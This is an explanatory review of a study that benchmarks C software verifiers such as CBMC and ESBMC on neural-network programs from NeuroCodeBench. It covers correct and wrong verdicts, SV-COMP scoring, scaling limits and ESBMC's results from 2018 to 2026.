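Manino and colleagues tested the versions of the tools that entered SV-COMP 2024. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four processor cores per program.

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
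| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |

(The study's text gives 440 programs without a verdict for CBMC, but its table adds up to 420, which is also the number needed to reach 912.)

On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts, almost half of the total, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. ESBMC came second with 162 correct verdicts, and none of its verdicts were wrong. Only 71 of Pinaka's 153 "unsafe" verdicts were correct.

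Some correct verdicts may have been luck. About half the programs are unsafe, so a tool that guessed would often be right. Guessing can't explain 162 correct verdicts in a row, but a tool can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, for instance by finding an impossible counterexample to a property that does fail. Almost all the wrong verdicts appeared within the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread over the whole 900 seconds.

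All five researchers behind the study help to develop ESBMC, which they disclose. To avoid favouring it, they used the published competition version without changes and treated it as an external tool. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but they also designed the benchmark. About two-thirds of its programs come from the 2023 version, which ESBMC's developers had used to correct their tool before the 2024 competition. (Other teams had the same opportunity.)

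The new programs are therefore a fairer test of ESBMC. They make up nearly all of three categories: single layers, encoded SAT formulas and Lipschitz-bounded networks. ESBMC solved 104 of the 290 programs in those categories and made no mistakes, so its lack of mistakes doesn't depend on programs its developers had already seen.

The choice of competitors is harder to correct for. In 2023, Manino and colleagues left out VeriAbs and VeriAbsL because of their licences and BRICK because of technical problems. None of the three is among the eight tools in the later study either.

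### False alarms and false proofs

CBMC's 121 errors were all false alarms. It produces a trace for every alarm, which a user can replay to check whether the alarm is real. Manino and colleagues replayed the traces for CBMC's false alarms on encoded SAT formulas and found that the outputs met the requirement. With this extra step, CBMC can be useful for finding bugs despite its error rate. Pinaka doesn't provide traces, so its users can't filter its alarms this way.

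PeSCo's ten errors were more serious because it reported unsafe networks as safe. Each network encoded a satisfiable formula, and a satisfying assignment is a counterexample. Someone who relied on PeSCo would have accepted those networks and had no trace to check.

SV-COMP's scoring reflects this difference. A correct "safe" earns two points and a correct "unsafe" earns one, while a wrong "safe" loses 32 points and a wrong "unsafe" loses 16. ESBMC would score 238 points under these rules for the results in the table above, CPAchecker 55, 2LS 26 and DIVINE 15. The other four would score below zero, and CBMC would be last with −1,499, although it has by far the most correct verdicts. Someone looking for bugs might still prefer CBMC, since they can replay every trace. Neither CBMC nor ESBMC called an unsafe program safe, but ESBMC gave ten more correct "safe" verdicts, so someone who needs proofs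 would prefer it.

### Supplying the missing maths functions

Many of the false alarms come from functions in `math.h`. CBMC usually treats the result of such a function as any possible number, sometimes limited to a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine.

Manino and colleagues tested whether the tools would do better with real code for these functions. They added the source code from either MUSL or CORE-MATH to every program and ran the eight tools again. Only 180 of the programs call functions from `math.h`. The table gives the number of correct and wrong verdicts on the whole benchmark:

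| Tool | No added code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 14 correct, 0 wrong | 0, 0 | 13, 0 |
| CBMC | 371 correct, 121 wrong | 354, 25 | 375, 69 |
| CPAchecker | 37 correct, 0 wrong | 46, 17 | 39, 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 correct, 0 wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 correct, 0 wrong | 147, 3 | 131, 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 correct, 10 wrong | 46, 45 | 48, 10 |
| Pinaka | 115 correct, 82 wrong | 123, 5 | 112, 24 |
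| UAutomizer | 36 correct, 12 wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Total | 793 correct, 225 wrong | 716, 95 | 718, 103 |

The study's abstract describes this as "no visible improvements". That is fair for correct verdicts, which fell by about a tenth. But wrong verdicts fell by more than half with either library, mainly because CBMC and Pinaka raised far fewer false alarms, so the added code was a clear improvement for these two tools.

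ESBMC did slightly worse. Adding MUSL produced three false alarms, although it should have made little difference because ESBMC already uses some of MUSL's code internally. Manino and colleagues ran the programs on ESBMC's counterexamples and confirmed that the assertions held. They don't explain why ESBMC's built-in copy of the code avoids the problem.

CPAchecker and PeSCo reached more verdicts with MUSL, but most of their verdicts on the 180 programs were wrong. They reached fewer with CORE-MATH, possibly because it often calculates in double precision and then rounds the result. CPAchecker still rejected some functions, such as `tanhf`, even when the file included their code.

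With MUSL added, 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer returned "unknown" for all 912 programs, including the 732 that never call a function from `math.h`. The study's claim that the extra code had little effect on those 732 programs is true only of the other five tools.

MUSL doesn't always round correctly, but the labels are based on correct rounding. A few verdicts counted as wrong in the MUSL column could therefore be right for the code the tool analysed. This is unlikely to explain most of PeSCo's 45 errors, because ten of them also occurred without MUSL.

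### How large a network the tools can check

Performance dropped sharply between single layers and whole networks. The last column gives the average share of programs that the eight tools solved correctly:

| Category | Programs | Correct, ESBMC | Correct, CBMC | Wrong, CBMC | Average of eight tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 72 | 69 | 7 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 27 | 23 | 33 | 25% |
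| Maths functions | 58 | 25 | 22 | 33 | 16% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 16 | 55 | 0 | 9.8% |
| Encoded SAT formulas | 96 | 16 | 41 | 24 | 7.6% |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6 | 45 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Single layers were easier for the verifiers than single maths functions. The layers have only two to ten elements, and fewer than half of the layer programs call `math.h`.

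The tools differed widely, although the averages were in single digits. CBMC solved 257 of the 711 programs with whole networks (36%), ESBMC solved 38 (about 5%), and 2LS, CPAchecker, DIVINE and UAutomizer solved none.

Manino and colleagues looked more closely at where ESBMC reaches its limit:

- **Lipschitz-bounded networks.** Ten of the 16 programs that ESBMC solved have layers with four neurons, the smallest size. By the study's formula, these networks have between 69 and 77 parameters. All the solved programs with larger layers were unsafe, so ESBMC only had to find one counterexample. With eight neurons per layer, or about 240 parameters, it couldn't prove a single property.
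- **Encoded SAT formulas.** ESBMC solved all 12 programs with five variables, whose networks have between 122 and 322 parameters. It solved four of the 12 with eight variables and none with more. The safe programs took much longer and were the first to time out.
- **Polynomial approximation.** ESBMC solved only the six simplest programs, and the rest timed out.

For the Lipschitz-bounded networks, properties were broadly hardest to check when their limit was close to the network's true maximum, as one would expect. For the polynomial networks, unsafe programs were easier to check than safe ones regardless of how close the limit was.

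ESBMC's memory use rose with the size of the network at first, then dropped to almost nothing for SAT networks with more than about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues believe ESBMC ran out of time on these larger networks while it was still building the formula, which usually takes less memory than solving it. If they are right, a faster solver wouldn't help with those networks, because ESBMC never runs it.

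Manino and colleagues report that earlier studies found similar limits. Matos, Lima Filho and colleagues (2024) found in *Counterexample guided neural network quantization refinement* that software verifiers timed out more often than network verifiers. In *C2TACO*, Magalhães, Woodruff and colleagues (2023) tried to prove that different matrix multiplication programs give the same result, but the verifiers couldn't do this for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Matrix multiplication is most of what a network does, so neural network code can be hard to verify even without activation functions.

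α,β-CROWN solved every ACAS Xu instance in the 2026 network competition, on networks with about 13,000 parameters. That is roughly 40 times the size of the largest SAT networks with five variables, the biggest group that ESBMC solved completely. The tasks and hardware differ, and α,β-CROWN ignores the network's rounding, so this is only a rough measure of the gap.

### Memory errors are easier to check

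The benchmark's assertions check a network's outputs, but a software verifier can also look for memory errors. Charalambous, Manino and Cordeiro (2024), in *Automated Repair of AI Code with Large Language Models and Formal Verification*, removed the assertions from 505 programs from the 2023 benchmark. They then used Mull, a tool that makes small changes to code, to produce about 81,000 variants, some of which contain bugs such as reads outside an array.

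ESBMC ran on 25,952 of the variants, with a limit of 300 seconds each. It was much more successful than on the original assertions. It did particularly well on the probability density and reinforcement learning networks, two of the categories where it couldn't verify any property of the outputs.

A likely reason is that the position a program reads in an array usually depends only on loop counters, so ESBMC can check it without reasoning about floating-point multiplication.

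Charalambous and colleagues used ESBMC's own verdicts to label the variants as safe or unsafe, so the experiment measures how often the tool reaches a verdict, not how often the verdict is correct. ESBMC still reached no verdict on a fairly large share of the variants, especially among the Hopfield networks.

### ESBMC's scores from 2018 to 2026

The competition keeps old versions of the tools, which allowed Manino and colleagues to run nine years of ESBMC on the same 912 programs:

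| Version | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 73 | 719 |
| 2019 | 113 | 57 | 34 | 89 | 619 |
| 2020 | 114 | 52 | 34 | 89 | 623 |
| 2021 | 119 | 92 | 34 | 81 | 586 |
| 2022 | 350 | 71 | 234 | 81 | 176 |
| 2023 | 345 | 91 | 210 | 85 | 181 |
| 2024 | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 134 | 97 | 10 | 0 | 671 |
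| 2026 | 59 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 798 |

ESBMC reported 584 programs as safe in 2022, but 234 of them were not. The developers traced the surge in "safe" verdicts, which had made ESBMC seem much better in 2022 and 2023, to a mistake in their implementation of k-induction. ESBMC had taken part in the competition with this mistake, and nobody noticed it until they released NeuroCodeBench in 2023. Without labels for the neural network programs, the extra "safe" verdicts would have looked like progress.

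The k-induction mistake doesn't explain every error. ESBMC gave 34 wrong "safe" verdicts in each of the three years before the surge, and more than 70 wrong "unsafe" verdicts every year from 2018 to 2023. These errors are another reason to be cautious about "safe" verdicts from the group's own neural network experiments of 2019 to 2021 that nobody has checked independently. The error rates don't carry over, because those experiments used different programs and mostly fixed-point arithmetic.

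The 2024 version made no errors. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the training phase that allows such quick improvements. Before each competition, the organisers run the tools on the tasks and publish the results, and the teams can fix bugs and submit new versions. Developers of other tools told Manino and colleagues that they had also fixed many errors in response to the benchmark. These fixes make the tools more reliable, but because they respond to the published programs, good results on those programs may not fully carry over to new ones.

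In 2025, the number of correct verdicts rose from 162 to 231, but that year's version also reported ten unsafe programs as safe. The 2026 version made no such errors, but its correct verdicts fell to 114. SV-COMP's scoring rules deduct 32 points for each of the ten errors, so the 2025 version would get 45 points. The 2026 version would get 173, and the 2024 version would still score highest, with 238.

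Manino and colleagues give no cause for the drop in 2026. All 798 programs without a verdict in 2026 timed out, whereas 212 had run out of memory in 2025. Removing whatever caused the ten errors may have made ESBMC slower, but that is a guess. Manino and colleagues also describe a gradual improvement since 2018, apart from the surge. The table supports this for reliability, but the 2026 version gives only four more correct verdicts than the 2018 version.

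### The official results for 2026

The second version of NeuroCodeBench joined the competition's task set in 2026. Manino and colleagues report that some tools improved afterwards, but less than they had after the first version.

The score table of SV-COMP (2026) has no separate category for neural networks. The closest is a category of 1,400 floating-point programs, with a maximum score of 2,371. It can't contain the whole benchmark, because only 429 of its programs are unsafe and NeuroCodeBench has 462 unsafe ones. The scores of some of the tools were:

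| Tool | Score on floating-point programs |
|---|---|
| ESBMC, with k-induction | 1,009 |
| VeriAbsL | 876 |
| BRICK | 828 |
| CPAchecker | 824 |
| UAutomizer | 757 |
| 2LS | 637 |
| PeSCo | 547 |
| DIVINE | 280 |
| Pinaka | −351 |
| CBMC | −785 |

ESBMC had the highest score in the category, despite its drop on NeuroCodeBench. VeriAbsL came second and BRICK tied for third. The study of eight tools included neither, though they are two of ESBMC's closest competitors on floating-point code. CBMC's negative score is consistent with its many false alarms, but CBMC took part without active support from its developers, as did 2LS, DIVINE, PeSCo and Pinaka.

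The organisers run the competition independently of ESBMC's developers, so these scores are a useful check on the group's own study. The scores are weaker evidence about proofs, because the competition compares a "safe" verdict on a floating-point program with the label but doesn't check the reasoning behind it. In most categories of this kind, a tool has to support a "safe" verdict with a witness that another program can examine. Beyer and Strejček list floating-point programs among the exceptions because the witness formats and the programs that check them are still too limited.
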